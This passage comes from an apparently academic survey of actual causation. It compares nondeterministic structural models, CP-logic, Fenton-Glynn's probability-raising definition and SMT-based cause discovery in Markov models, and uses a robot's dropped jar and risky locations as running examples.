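We also have good reasons to doubt that the right-hand grip had a settled result. Beckers points out that one can reject such hidden variables without rejecting determinism. Even if the state of the whole world determines what happens next, we may not be able to divide that state into neat variables, with one for the right hand that has a stable effect on the jar. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, whom Beckers quotes, add that some influences arise only after the action. A passing cart might have shaken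 the table just as the right hand closed. A hidden variable that settles the result in advance would have to reflect the cart and everything else that might have happened during a grip that never took place. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) goes further, arguing that even some simple nondeterministic models can't be extended into a deterministic one whose variables are all realistic.

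An investigator who leaves the outcome open doesn't have to resolve this dispute. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (Barbero, 2026) compares a cannonball with an atom of silver. We can predict only roughly where the cannonball will land, because we have ignored the wind. Many physicists think we can't predict exactly where the atom will hit a screen after passing through a certain magnetic apparatus, however much we know. In both cases we can write down a law that allows more than one result.

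### Equations with more than one possible result

Beckers turns this into a kind of structural causal model. Each equation gives a non-empty set of possible values, and a world is a solution if every variable has a value from its set. Let G be the hand the robot uses, and let H be 1 if it holds the jar and 0 if it drops it. Before the lift, the equation for H is:

- f(left) = {0, 1}
- f(right) = {0, 1}

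To work out what would have happened otherwise, we first write what actually happened into the equations. The robot used its left hand and dropped the jar, so f(left) becomes {0}, while f(right) stays the same because the robot didn't use its right hand. Beckers calls the result the "actualized refinement" of the model. We then intervene by setting G to "right", which leaves H as either 0 or 1.

Without the first step, we would have to conclude that if the robot had used its left hand, which it did, the jar might not have fallen. The step also prevents an imagined change from affecting unrelated events. In one of Barbero's examples, Bob tosses a coin that lands heads, while Alice stands still on a distant planet. Suppose we ask what would have happened if Alice had jumped. Under Halpern's general definition of an intervention, the coin might have landed tails, because the law for the coin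 allows either result. In Beckers's models, it would still have landed heads, provided the modeller hasn't listed Alice's jumping as an input to that law. The inputs are then the same as before, so the recorded result is kept.

This rule also addresses the problem of removing an action but keeping the environment's reaction to it. An investigator keeps a recorded reaction if its inputs stay the same, and otherwise uses the equation to determine which reactions were possible. For example, if the robot had used its right hand, the recorded slip of its left hand would no longer be relevant.

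The answer also depends on whether we observe the outcome before or after intervening. Beckers describes a patient who can receive one of two treatments, either of which may fail. If a doctor gives the less usual treatment and then sees that the patient doesn't recover, that treatment certainly failed. If the patient instead receives the usual treatment and doesn't recover, the less usual one might still have worked. In a deterministic model with a known context, both cases give the same answer about the less usual treatment.

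Investigators can easily confuse the two. Suppose an engineer tests the robot the next day and its right hand drops an identical jar. The test confirms that the right hand can drop such a jar, which we already knew, but it doesn't show that using the right hand would have made no difference in the accident. The engineer intervened and then observed the result, while the question about the accident requires us to observe first and then intervene.

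Leaving outcomes open has the drawback that uncertainty about one event spreads to the events that depend on it. In a game that Barbero describes, a player may toss a coin with the left hand, and tosses a second coin with the right hand only if the first lands heads. Suppose neither coin has been tossed. If the player had tossed the first coin, it might have landed heads or tails, and the second might have landed heads, landed tails or stayed in the player's hand. After a few more steps like this, the counterfactual would rule out very little.

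### "Would have" and "might have"

In a deterministic model, either "the right hand would have held the jar" or "the right hand would have dropped it" must be true. This is the principle of conditional excluded middle, which David Lewis rejected in 1973 and Beckers also rejects. In Beckers's models, "would" means that something happens in every solution, and "might" means that it happens in at least one. The right hand might have held the jar and might have dropped it, so neither "would" statement is true.

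We can now write the strong and weak readings of the but-for test in symbols. Suppose that X = x and Y = y actually occurred, and let x′ be some other value of X:

- [X ← x′] Y ≠ y: the outcome would have been absent.
- ⟨X ← x′⟩ Y ≠ y: the outcome might have been absent.

Beckers uses the second test, because a cause should give us some control over its effect, and that control can be imperfect. If using the other hand might have saved the jar, the choice of hand gave the robot some control over what happened to the jar. By this test, using the left hand caused the fall.

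This makes it very easy for a choice to count as a cause. Suppose the robot's left hand drops one jar in a hundred and its right hand drops ninety-nine. The robot uses its left hand and the jar falls. Using the left hand counts as a cause of the fall because the right hand might have held the jar, even though the left hand was much the better choice. The strong test is too strict. When every alternative is risky, the robot's choice never counts as a cause, even if it was by far the most dangerous option. Neither test takes into account how likely the alternatives were to go well, which people would usually want to know before criticising the robot.

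### Beckers's definition of actual causation

The weak but-for test still fails in cases of preemption. If Suzy hadn't thrown her rock, Billy's would certainly have broken the bottle, so we can't even say that the bottle might have survived. Beckers deals with this by allowing the investigator to simplify the model. We may delete an input from an equation if two conditions hold:

- The deleted input no longer has any path, direct or indirect, to the variable.
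- The remaining inputs, with their actual values, still guarantee the variable's actual value.

For other values of the remaining inputs, the new equation allows every result the old one could have given for any value of the deleted input. In effect, we replace the deleted input with nondeterminism. One event is an actual cause of another if, in the original model or some simplification of it, the second event might not have occurred without the first.

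In the bottle model, BS (the bottle shatters) depends on SH and BH (Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit). Suzy's rock hit, which guarantees that the bottle shatters, so we may delete BH from the equation. In the new equation, BS = 1 if SH = 1, and otherwise BS may be 0 or 1. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle might have survived, so her throw was a cause.

For Billy, we may delete either BH from the equation for BS or Billy's throw from the equation for BH. Either deletion cuts the only path from Billy's throw to the bottle, so the throw can't make a difference in any simplified model. It also makes no difference in the original model, so it isn't a cause.

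Halpern's definition required us to imagine that Billy threw accurately and somehow missed. Beckers's definition avoids that, but requires us to suppose that the bottle might survive a direct hit from Billy's rock. Beckers allows this because we learn causal models from limited evidence and usually settle on the simplest one that fits. The real world may permit more than our model does, and the simplified models represent some of these further possibilities. A claim of actual causation is then a very weak claim of dependence, but it can still show that a proposed model is wrong, which may explain how such claims help scientists learn the structure of a system. It is less clear why someone who already knows exactly how the bottle broke should care about them.

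The jar, which might have stayed in the robot's right hand, needs no simplification. But Beckers gives an example relevant to hidden variables for actions nobody took. Suppose Suzy stays at home and Billy breaks the bottle. Suzy's failure to throw obviously didn't cause the bottle to break. The definition Beckers preferred in 2021 gives this result until the modeller adds an ordinary variable for whether Suzy is accurate. It then counts her failure to throw as a cause. The new definition doesn't have this problem. Beckers would leave the variable out anyway and say only that Suzy may hit or miss if she throws, and doesn't hit if she doesn't throw.

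### When the hand makes no difference to what is possible

The equation for the jar gives the same set of possible results, {0, 1}, whichever hand the robot uses. In a deterministic model, we can delete an input that never changes the result. Technical papers often identify a variable's inputs this way, by checking which ones can make a difference to the equation. If we did this for the jar, we would delete the robot's hand, and the fall would have no cause in the model. Intervening on the hand would then not affect the fall, so we would conclude that the robot would also have dropped the jar with its right hand.

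Barbero raises the problem with a similar example. Bob has two coins, tosses the first, and gets heads. Either coin can land heads or tails, so the choice of coin makes no difference to what is possible. Yet it seems clear that if Bob had tossed the other coin, it might have landed tails. Barbero concludes that we can't tell from the equations alone what depends on what, and that the modeller has to list each variable's parents (its direct inputs) separately.

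A variable's parents may then differ from its direct causes. Roughly, a variable is a direct cause of another if intervening on it can change the other's range of values while everything else stays the same. Bob's choice of coin is a direct cause of how the toss lands, even though it is an idle input. Conversely, if a modeller writes Z = X + Y but also lists U as a parent of Z, U is a parent but not a direct cause.

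Like Barbero, Beckers lists the parents separately, and adds another reason for doing so. The left hand may drop jars far more often than the right, even though each sometimes drops them and sometimes doesn't. A method that considers only which outcomes are possible, and not how probable they are, would miss this difference.

We can't find the missing connection from evidence about what is possible either. Beckers shows that a scientist could perform every possible experiment, record every result that can occur, and still not know that the choice of treatment matters to the patient. The results would fit just as well with a model in which recovery doesn't depend on treatment. For the jar, we need either evidence that one hand fails more often than the other or some knowledge of how hands and jars work.

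Barbero and Beckers disagree about what happens when an intervention sets a variable to the value it already had. Suppose Bob chose a coin, tossed it and got heads, and we intervene to set his choice to that same coin. Barbero treats this as a new toss, which may land tails. Beckers holds that the coin still lands heads, because that is what happened when Bob tossed it. Beckers objects that Barbero has confused a counterfactual about this toss with a prediction about the next one. Barbero replies that causal statements keep their predictive power only if the intervention is treated as a new toss.

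The two versions serve different purposes. An investigator who asks why this jar fell should hold the recorded slip fixed, as Beckers does. An engineer deciding whether to let the robot lift the next jar with its left hand should not assume that the hand will slip again. Under both versions, the right hand might have held the jar.

### Combining the two options

Hidden variables give every counterfactual a definite answer, which suits a court that has to reach a decision. They also let an investigator use Halpern's definition unchanged. But the answer may depend on a value that nobody could ever observe. If we leave the outcome open, we don't have to invent that value, but we may learn only that things might have gone better.

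An investigator can use both options in the same case. Beckers's models can include hidden variables when there is good reason to believe in them. For the jar, we could include a variable for whether it was wet, which the investigator can check by looking for water on the glass, and leave the rest of the uncertainty open. If the jar was wet, either hand would have dropped it, so the choice of hand wasn't a cause. If it was dry, either hand might have held it or dropped it, so the right hand might have prevented the drop.

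### Rules that make the choice explicit

CP-logic, short for causal probabilistic logic, is a rule language that leaves untried outcomes open in much the same way. Each rule, or "law", describes one causal mechanism and lists its possible effects with their probabilities. With made-up numbers, the laws for the jar could be:

- (Dropped : 0.3) ← GripLeft
- (Dropped : 0.2) ← GripRight

The first law means that if the robot grips the jar with its left hand, the robot drops the jar with probability 0.3; otherwise nothing happens. A CP-logic model generates a tree that branches whenever a law with several possible effects applies. Each branch is one way events could unfold.

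Beckers and Vennekens (2014), in *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic*, explain how to use such a story to answer counterfactual questions. Laws that applied in the story keep the effects they had, and laws that didn't apply keep all their possible effects. If Suzy never throws, for example, they think we cannot say how accurate her throw would have been. An outcome counterfactually depends on an event if, without the event, there is a nonzero chance that the outcome would not have happened. This is the "might" version of the but-for test, expressed in probabilities.

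In CP-logic, we remove an event by preventing every law from producing it. If we remove the left-hand grip from the jar model above, the robot doesn't grip the jar at all. To compare the two hands, we have to make the alternative explicit by adding a law that the robot uses its right hand if it doesn't use its left. If we then remove the left-hand grip, the jar has a 0.8 chance of staying in the robot's hand, so the fall depends on the left-hand grip.

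CP-logic and the independent choice logic may assign all the same probabilities and still give different answers to counterfactual questions. In Finzi and Lukasiewicz's translation, the total choice includes a result for each possible pickup, whether or not the robot attempts it. CP-logic selects an effect only when a law applies.

P-log, another rule language, lets a modeller declare that a quantity takes a random value from a given range. It also distinguishes between observing a value and setting one, so an investigator can record the fall as an observation and the use of the right hand as an intervention. But an investigator who simply adds both to the same program is asking about a right-hand lift in which the jar fell, like the engineer who tested the robot the next day.

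### Order and persistence

Khan and colleagues doubt that equation models, including Beckers's, can properly represent the order of events or a property that comes and goes. This matters for the robot that crossed two risky locations. If the environment reacted with Vul at both I1 and I2, the procedure for complete logs excludes the move to I2 as a cause.

Suppose we write this as an equation in which the robot ends up vulnerable if the reaction was Vul at either I1 or I2. Vul at I2 would have been enough by itself, so Beckers's definition allows us to delete the reaction at I1 from the equation. After that deletion, the robot might have been safe at the end of the trip if it had not moved to I2, so the move counts as a cause.

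A modeller can avoid this by using variables for whether the robot *became* vulnerable at each location. It can become vulnerable at I2 only if it wasn't vulnerable already. Beckers's definition then gives the same result as the log. This method also separated Suzy from Billy, using a variable for whose rock hit. But the modeller has to notice that the order matters and write it into the equations by hand.

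CP-logic deals with order more directly, because each branch of the tree shows the order in which the laws applied. Beckers and Vennekens (2012), in *Counterfactual dependency and actual causation in CP-logic and structural models*, consider this a fundamental difference from structural models, which they call static. By their definition, we find the point where the outcome first occurred and ignore any law that could still apply but hadn't yet. We ignore Billy's rock because it arrived after the bottle broke, and we can ignore the reaction at I2 for the same reason.

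Persistence is harder, because in CP-logic a statement that becomes true stays true. This works for a broken bottle or a robot that nobody can repair. But if one hacker takes over a car, the driver recovers it and another hacker takes it over, the modeller needs a separate statement for each time, such as "hacked at time 5".

Finzi and Lukasiewicz do this in their models. Each property has a separate variable for every moment, and a rule carries it forward. For example, the robot is carrying an object at time T + 1 if it was carrying it at time T and didn't put it down. So equation models can represent persistence. The complaint is mainly that the modeller has to do a lot of work that successor-state axioms do automatically.

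The situation calculus can also leave the result of an untried action open. An investigator can replace the recorded left-hand grip with a right-hand one and consider every reaction in the environment's choice set. But later actions in the log may no longer make sense after this change. Suppose the robot next swept up broken glass. If the right hand had held the jar, there would have been nothing to sweep, and the axioms specify only what the robot could have done next. An equation model can include an equation for the robot's later decisions, so we can work out what it would have done with the jar still in its hand.

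## Adding probabilities

The weak but-for test and the definitions of possible and certain causes depend only on what is possible. We can conclude from the robot's log that the move to I2 may have been a cause of the vulnerability, but we need probabilities to say how likely this is. Suppose that entering I1 makes the robot vulnerable with probability 0.1, that entering I2 does so with probability 0.4, and that the two risks are independent.

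| Course | Reaction at I1 | Reaction at I2 | Probability | Vulnerable at the end? | Was the move to I2 a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vul | Vul | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | Yes | No |
| B | Vul | NotVul | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | Yes | No |
| C | NotVul | Vul | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | Yes | Yes |
| D | NotVul | NotVul | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | No | – |

The robot ends the trip vulnerable in A, B and C, so the chance of this is 0.46. We can use these numbers to calculate how likely an action was to be a cause of the outcome and how much the action raised the chance of that outcome. These two quantities are easy to confuse.

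### How likely it is that the action was a cause

Given that the robot ended up vulnerable, the move to I2 was a cause with probability 0.36/0.46, or about 0.78. The move to I1 was a cause in A, B and C, so it was a cause with probability 1. If every course has a nonzero probability, certain causes in Khan and colleagues' sense always have probability 1, and possible causes have a probability above 0.

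Pearl gave a general formula for this, which Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, compare with a measure of their own:

P(x caused y | e) = P(U_xy ∩ U_e) / P(U_e)

Here e is the evidence, U_e is the set of contexts consistent with it, and U_xy is the set of contexts in which x is an actual cause of y. For the robot, a context is a pair of reactions, one for each risky location. The formula works with any definition of actual cause, and its result depends on the evidence. If the robot had checked its condition at I1, the probability for the move to I2 would be 1 if the check showed "unharmed" and 0 if it showed "vulnerable".

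Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* mentions work by Tian and Pearl on estimating a different quantity, the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the candidate cause. The two can differ when there is a backup. Suppose each of the robot's two worn switches has an even chance of blowing the fuse. Given that the fuse is blown, the probability that the first press blew it is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. But in half of those cases the second press would have blown it anyway, so the probability that the fuse would have survived without the first press is one third.

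### How far the action raised the chance

If the robot had stopped at I1, it would have ended the trip vulnerable with probability 0.10. Going on to I2 raised that probability to 0.46. Unlike the 0.78, these figures don't depend on how the trip turned out, and a planner could have calculated them before the robot set off.

Neither the increase in risk from a move nor the probability that the move was a cause can replace the other. Suppose the robot could also have continued from I1 through a different location with a risk of 0.4. Choosing I2 over that location would not have raised the risk, but the move to I2 would still have been a cause with probability 0.78. Now suppose a sensor reading shows that the robot was already vulnerable at I1. Then the move to I2 was certainly not a cause, but a plan that includes I2 is still much riskier than one that ends at I1.

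The mistake is easy to make because we can calculate 0.78 from the other two figures: (0.46 − 0.10)/0.46 ≈ 0.78. This works only because going to I2 can harm the robot but never help it. Suppose I2 had a repair station that fixed half of the robots that arrived vulnerable, and that I2 did these robots no further harm. The chance of ending vulnerable would then be 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41. The same calculation would give (0.41 − 0.10)/0.41 ≈ 0.76, but the correct probability that the move was a cause would be 0.36/0.41 ≈ 0.88.

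Beckers and Vennekens suggest ranking causes by the probability that the outcome would not have happened without them, given the reactions that actually occurred. In course C, the move to I2 scores 1, because the robot was unharmed at I1 and would certainly have stayed safe if it had stopped there. In A and B, the move scores 0. Before the trip, the chance of staying safe by stopping at I1 was 0.90. An investigator who doesn't know which course occurred can average the scores for A, B and C, weighted by their probabilities, which again gives 0.78.

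Urbaniak and colleagues think that Pearl's formula leaves out how reliable the cause was. In Pearl's example, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another shoots a hole in the canteen, and we don't know whether the traveller drank first. If a toxicologist finds cyanide in the body, the poisoner caused the death with probability 1. Now suppose the dose was weak enough to kill only one time in ten, but it did kill the traveller. The probability is still 1, but Urbaniak and colleagues think the poisoner should count as less responsible than before. Their own measure averages over many ways of holding other variables fixed, and checks in each case whether the death depends on the candidate cause. With the weaker dose, the poisoner's score drops from 1/3 to 5/24.

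The score drops because the new model has one more variable to hold fixed, which changes the weights in the average, not because the poison is weak. The calculation takes it as given that the dose was fatal, so it doesn't use the one-in-ten figure, and a poison that kills ninety-nine times in a hundred would also score 5/24. Pearl's number seems right as an answer to who killed the traveller. An investigator can report the strength of the dose separately.

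### Causes that lower the chance of their effects

Philosophers have often tried to define a cause as an event that raises the probability of its effect. Ordinary conditional probabilities are unsuitable for this definition. A storm is more likely when the barometer needle points to "storm", but moving the needle doesn't cause a storm. Fenton-Glynn therefore uses P(φ | do(X = x)), the probability φ would have if an intervention set X to x.

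Even with this correction, an event can raise the chance of an outcome without causing it, or cause it while lowering its chance. In Fenton-Glynn's example, two crime bosses, Corleone and Barzini, each order a gunman to kill a police chief. Corleone's gunman, Sonny, shoots with probability 0.9 and, if he shoots, kills with probability 0.5. Barzini's gunman, Turk, arrives later and gets his chance only if Sonny hasn't fired, because even a miss would lead the chief's guards to take him to safety. Turk would then shoot with probability 0.9 and kill with probability 0.9. As it happens, Sonny shoots and kills the chief. The chances of the chief's death are:

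- with both orders: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531
- without Corleone's order: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- without Barzini's order: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

Corleone's order caused the death, but it lowered the chance of death from 0.81 to 0.531 by letting a poor shot get in the way of a good one. Barzini's order raised the chance from 0.45 to 0.531 but didn't cause the death, since Turk never fired. In courses A and B, the robot's move to I2 is like Barzini's order, because it raised the chance of vulnerability but had nothing to do with the harm.

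Fenton-Glynn's solution is to keep the structure of Halpern and Pearl's definition and replace "the outcome would have been absent" with "the outcome would have been less likely". X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and φ both actually occurred.
2. We can divide the model's variables, apart from the hidden ones, into a set Z that includes X and a set W of all the others, and find an alternative setting x′ for X and a setting w′ for W, such that:
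   - (a) P(φ | do(X = x, W = w′)) > P(φ | do(X = x′, W = w′)); and
   - (b) the left-hand side stays above the right-hand side when we also set any of the variables in Z to their actual values on the left.
3. X is minimal: no smaller part of it gives the same probabilities in condition 2.

The setting w′ may include values the variables never had, as in Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions. Condition 2(b) requires that the process leading from the cause to the outcome actually ran to completion.

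To test Corleone's order, we keep Barzini's order in place and suppose that Turk doesn't shoot. The chief then dies with probability 0.45 if Corleone gives the order and almost 0 if he doesn't. Adding the fact that Sonny shot raises 0.45 to 0.5, so 2(b) holds as well and the order is a cause. For Barzini's order to make a comparable difference, we have to suppose that Sonny doesn't shoot. The chance of death is then 0.81 with Barzini's order and almost 0 without it. But Turk did not in fact shoot, and once we add this, the chance is almost 0 with or without the order. Condition 2(b) therefore fails, and Barzini's order is not a cause.

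The same condition handles processes that fail by chance. Suppose that neither gunman shoots and the chief dies of an unrelated heart attack. Corleone's order still made the death more likely, but this increase disappears once we add the fact that Sonny didn't shoot. In *Actual Causation by Probabilistic Active Paths*, Twardy and Korb instead use "soft" interventions, which set the probabilities of intermediate events rather than whether they occur. Sonny's chance of shooting therefore stays at 0.9 even though he didn't shoot, and Corleone's order counts as relevant to the death. Twardy and Korb are defining causal relevance, which is broader than actual causation, but the order doesn't seem relevant to a heart attack in any sense.

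The definition also works for the robot if the model has variables for whether it became vulnerable at each location. In course C, we hold fixed that the robot did not become vulnerable at I1. The move to I2 then raises the chance of vulnerability from 0 to 0.4, and adding the fact that the robot became vulnerable at I2 raises it to 1, so the move is a cause. In A and B, we may still suppose that the robot did not become vulnerable at I1, but it did not become vulnerable at I2 either, and adding this fact lowers the chance to 0, so the move is not a cause. Since the verdict depends on the course, an investigator who doesn't know which one occurred still needs Pearl's formula, which again gives 0.78.

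When an action has several alternatives, Fenton-Glynn thinks we should say which one we are comparing it with. Suppose a patient's probability of recovery is 0.1 with no medicine, 0.9 with one dose and 0.5 with two. A doctor gives two doses and the patient recovers. Giving two doses rather than none caused the recovery, but giving two rather than one did not.

Whether adding probabilities helps with the robot whose left hand drops one jar in a hundred and whose right hand drops ninety-nine depends on which variables the model includes. If the robot uses its left hand and the jar falls, we would like to say that using the left hand rather than the right was not a cause. A model with variables only for the choice of hand and the fall gives this result. If the model also has variables for whether each hand slips, using the left hand rather than the right becomes a cause. The right hand didn't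 slip, because the robot never used it, and if we hold this fixed, the right hand would have saved the jar. Corleone's order was a cause for the same reason. Probabilities therefore don't remove the earlier problem of holding fixed a reaction to an action that nobody took.

### Searching for causes automatically

*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) adapts Fenton-Glynn's definition so that a computer can search for causes. It models a system as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The chains have no loops except at final states, which the system never leaves.

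In their main example, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on a hill at position 0.6. Each state records the car's position, its velocity and the acceleration its controller has chosen. From the start, noise takes the car with equal probability to one of two states. In s1 it is at position 0.3, moving slowly, and the controller accelerates forwards. In s2 it is at 0.4, moving faster, and the controller doesn't accelerate. The car fails if it comes to a stop short of the flag. Rafieioskouei and colleagues calculate two probabilities:

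- failing after passing through s1: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.345
- failing without passing through s1: 0.5 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15

Since 0.345 is greater than 0.15, they conclude that s1 is the cause of failure. Their general formula, with C for the cause and E for the effect, is:

∃σ ∀σ′: P_σ(¬E U (C ∧ P>0(◇E))) > P_σ′(¬C U E), and σ and σ′ agree on W

U means "until" and ◇ means "eventually". The state σ is the root of the "actual world" and σ′ is the root of the "counterfactual world". Each world is a tree of everything that could happen from its root. W contains the facts to hold fixed. The two trees agree on W if these facts change in the same order in both, however long each value lasts. In the car example, W is empty.

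The printed formula doesn't match the calculation. Its left-hand side is the probability of reaching the cause while failure is still possible, which for s1 is 0.5, not 0.345. Under this formula s2 would also be a cause of failure, because the car reaches s2 with probability 0.5, which exceeds the 0.345 probability that it fails without passing through s2. The formula also lets σ′ range over every state, including those in which the car has already failed. In those states the right-hand side is 1, so nothing could satisfy the formula. Both problems are easy to fix by requiring on the left that the effect follow the cause and by starting both trees from the same state, as the calculation does.

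A third problem is that the figures 0.345 and 0.15 are shares of all runs, so they depend on how often the car reaches s1. If noise took the car there only three times in ten, the figures would be 0.207 and 0.21, and s1 would no longer be a cause. Yet 69% of cars that reach s1 would still fail, compared with 30% of those that reach s2. Fenton-Glynn's condition 2(a) would not be affected, because it compares the risk under each setting.

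To find causes, Rafieioskouei and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The solver searches for a function that marks which states belong to the cause. Each state also has variables for the probabilities in the formula, and equations link these to the variables of the next states. For example, the probability of failing without meeting the cause is 1 in a failed state and 0 in a state that belongs to the cause or where the run has ended safely. In any other state, it is the average of this probability over the next states, weighted by how likely each state is. If the solver can satisfy all the constraints, the function it returns identifies the cause.

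This is slow for large chains, so they first merge similar states into groups, such as all states with a position between 0.4 and 0.6 and a velocity below 0.03. The members of a group can have different chances of failure, so the group has a range instead of a single number. The solver must then show that the lowest value on the left exceeds the highest value on the right. A cause that passes this stricter test is also a cause in the original chain. If no group passes, the program splits one and tries again. It picks either the group whose members differ most in their chance of failure or the one with the most distinct sets of next-step probabilities.

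In the car example, the group containing s1 fails the test at first because its value is 0.1, below 0.15. The chances of failure within the group range from 0.2 to 0.9. After the program splits the group into three, s1 passes with its original value of 0.345, which is above 0.15.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested the method on the car, a simulated lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot that had to reach a set speed or altitude. For the largest chain in each case, the average running times in seconds were:

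| Case | States | No grouping | Grouping, split by number of options | Grouping, split by range of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 27,547 | 18 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Lunar lander | 47,915 | 39 | 11 | 9.9 |
| F-16, speed | 13,842 | 9,582 | 634 | 396 |
| F-16, altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 | 490 | 320 |

Grouping cut the longest search from more than two and a half hours to under seven minutes, but it doesn't always help. For one F-16 chain of 403 states, the solver took 13 seconds without grouping and 40 seconds with the first way of splitting. The shape of the chain also affects solving time. The F-16 chains, which are long with few branches, took far longer than lander chains of similar size.

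In one altitude run, the aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to about 1,400 feet. The program identified a state at 1,293 feet from which failure was certain. The aircraft had climbed so fast that the autopilot corrected sharply with the elevator, which produced more negative G-force than the safety limit allowed. From a similar state at 1,241 feet, the chance of failure was only 0.19.

### One run or the whole system?

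Rafieioskouei and colleagues intend to find actual causes, but their formula no longer concerns a single run. Fenton-Glynn's first condition requires the cause and the outcome to have occurred, while their formula only requires that some scenario with a positive probability contain both. The calculation doesn't use a log, so two robots of the same design would get the same verdict even if one became vulnerable at I1 and the other at I2. The formula also lacks an equivalent of condition 2(b), which kept Barzini's order from being a cause. The result is a general claim that failures in this system more often pass through a certain state than avoid it, which is useful to a designer but doesn't establish why a particular car failed.

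A Markov chain also doesn't represent options the agent didn't take. In a chain for the robot's trip, every run includes the same four actions. Every run therefore passes through the state just after the harmless message, so the robot ends up vulnerable with probability 0.46 if it passes through that state and 0 if it doesn't. That state would then count as a "cause". Rafieioskouei and colleagues exclude the starting state from the candidates because it belongs to both trees, and they would need to exclude this state too.

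Finally, the causes they find are states, which mix the agent's decisions with the environment's reactions. The state s1 includes both the controller's choice to accelerate and a position and velocity that noise produced. No minimality condition removes the parts that made no difference. To find out whether the controller's choice mattered, an investigator would have to vary it while keeping the position and velocity the same.

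### Leaving the agent's choices open

A Markov decision process does have a place for the agent's options. In each state the agent picks an action, and the action determines the probabilities of the next states. A rule for picking actions is called a scheduler. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2022), in *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, proposed a definition of causes for these models, which Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022), in *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, extended. A set of states is a cause of an effect if, for every scheduler that can reach the set:

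P(effect | the run reaches the set) > P(effect)

The effect must also come after the cause. The strict version of the definition requires the inequality to hold for each state in the set, while the global version requires it only for the set as a whole. In one example, a system moves to each of three states with probability 1/3. The effect always follows the first state, c1, and follows each of the other two with probability 1/4, so its overall probability is 1/2. By itself, c1 is a cause because it raises that probability to 1. The set of c1 and a second state, c2, is a global cause because the effect follows it with probability 5/8. It is not a strict cause, because c2 alone lowers the probability to 1/4.

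Baier and colleagues compare causes using measures from statistics. Precision is the probability that the effect follows the cause, and recall is the probability that, if the effect occurred, the cause came before it. Adding c2 to c1 raises recall from 2/3 to 5/6 but lowers precision from 1 to 5/8. For the robot, the probability of 0.78 is the recall of "became vulnerable at I2".

The inequality is hard to satisfy for every scheduler. In another example, a state satisfies it for every agent that chooses with the same odds each time it is in a given situation. The state does not satisfy it for an agent that chooses differently on its second visit, because the overall chance of the effect is 5/16 and the chance after the supposed cause is 1/4. A check for causes must therefore consider agents with memory. Baier and colleagues have a fast method for the strict version, but for the global version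 they show only that the problem is in coNP, a class that includes problems with no known fast solution.

Oddly, an action can also fail the requirement because one possible scheduler always takes it. Suppose the robot can choose at I1 between stopping and going on, and the candidate cause is "enters I2". Under the scheduler that always goes on, the chance of ending vulnerable is 0.46 whether or not we condition on entering I2, so the inequality fails. "Becomes vulnerable at I2" passes easily, but the environment determines whether that happens. To test the robot's decision, we have to compare one scheduler with another. Baier and colleagues mention a logic by Dimitrova and others that can do this. For the robot, we would again compare 0.46 with 0.10.

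These definitions explicitly describe the system rather than a single run. An operator can use them to identify which states to avoid or watch for, but an investigator with a log still has to work out which course of events occurred.

### Where the probabilities come from

Fenton-Glynn requires the probabilities in a model to be objective chances, including those that would hold after an intervention, but investigators have only estimates. Rafieioskouei and colleagues suggest counting how often each state occurs in experiments, and a study of a robot that pours marbles takes its probabilities from a simulation. For their tests, however, Rafieioskouei and colleagues added noise to deterministic simulators and drew the probabilities at random. Their running times are still informative, but the causes they found are not evidence of how real aircraft fail. Urbaniak and colleagues learn their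 models from data, and they point out that many mechanisms can fit the same data equally well.

Errors in the estimated risks affect the two uses of probability differently. If both of the robot's risks were really ten times smaller, at 0.01 and 0.04, the move to I2 would still have been a cause with probability 0.80, but it would have raised the chance of vulnerability only from 0.01 to about 0.05. An investigator who knows only that I2 is about four times as risky as I1 can therefore reach a fairly reliable verdict about the cause.

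An error in one of the risks affects the result more. If the risk at I1 were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the probability that the move to I2 was a cause would fall from 0.78 to 0.28/0.58, or about 0.48. Anyone who judges by what is more likely than not would then change their mind about where the harm occurred. With the risk at I2 fixed at 0.4, the probability falls below 0.5 when the risk at I1 exceeds about 0.29.

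Very small errors can matter if they turn an impossible reaction into a possible one. If I1 were perfectly safe, the move to I2 would be a certain cause. With a risk of 0.001 at I1, it is only a possible cause, although its probability is still above 0.99.

The assumption that the risks are independent also needs checking. Suppose the figure of 0.4 comes from robots that entered I2 without passing through I1. Some robots may have outdated software that makes them easy to attack anywhere, so those that survive I1 would tend to be less vulnerable at I2. If I2 would also have harmed every robot that I1 harms, the probability that the move to I2 was a cause is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If no robot is vulnerable at both locations, it is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. The range is narrow only because I1 is much less risky than I2. If both locations had a risk of 0.4, the probability could be anything from 0 to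 0.5. The operator could avoid the problem by measuring the risk at I2 only on robots that had come through I1 unharmed.

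## Judging whether the agent is responsible for what it caused

The robot's move to I1 was certainly a cause of its becoming vulnerable, and its move to I2 probably was too. Neither finding makes the robot responsible. If a motorist drives onto a railway crossing illegally and a train hits the car, the train driver helped cause the death but isn't responsible for it. The same goes for a hotel guest who turns on a light and sets off a short circuit. Beckers uses both cases in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* to show that responsibility also depends on what the agent could have foreseen. An agent is responsible for an outcome, on this account, if three conditions hold:

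1. Control: the agent had control over its action.
2. Causation: the action caused the outcome.
3. Belief: the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible for the outcome by acting differently.

Philosophers argue about the control condition because it raises the problem of free will. Beckers makes the condition easy for machines to meet, counting any action that results from the correct operation of a system's program as under its control. A robot meets the condition if it drives into I1, but not if someone pushes it there. Porter and colleagues, who hold that no AI system can choose to act differently, would require more.

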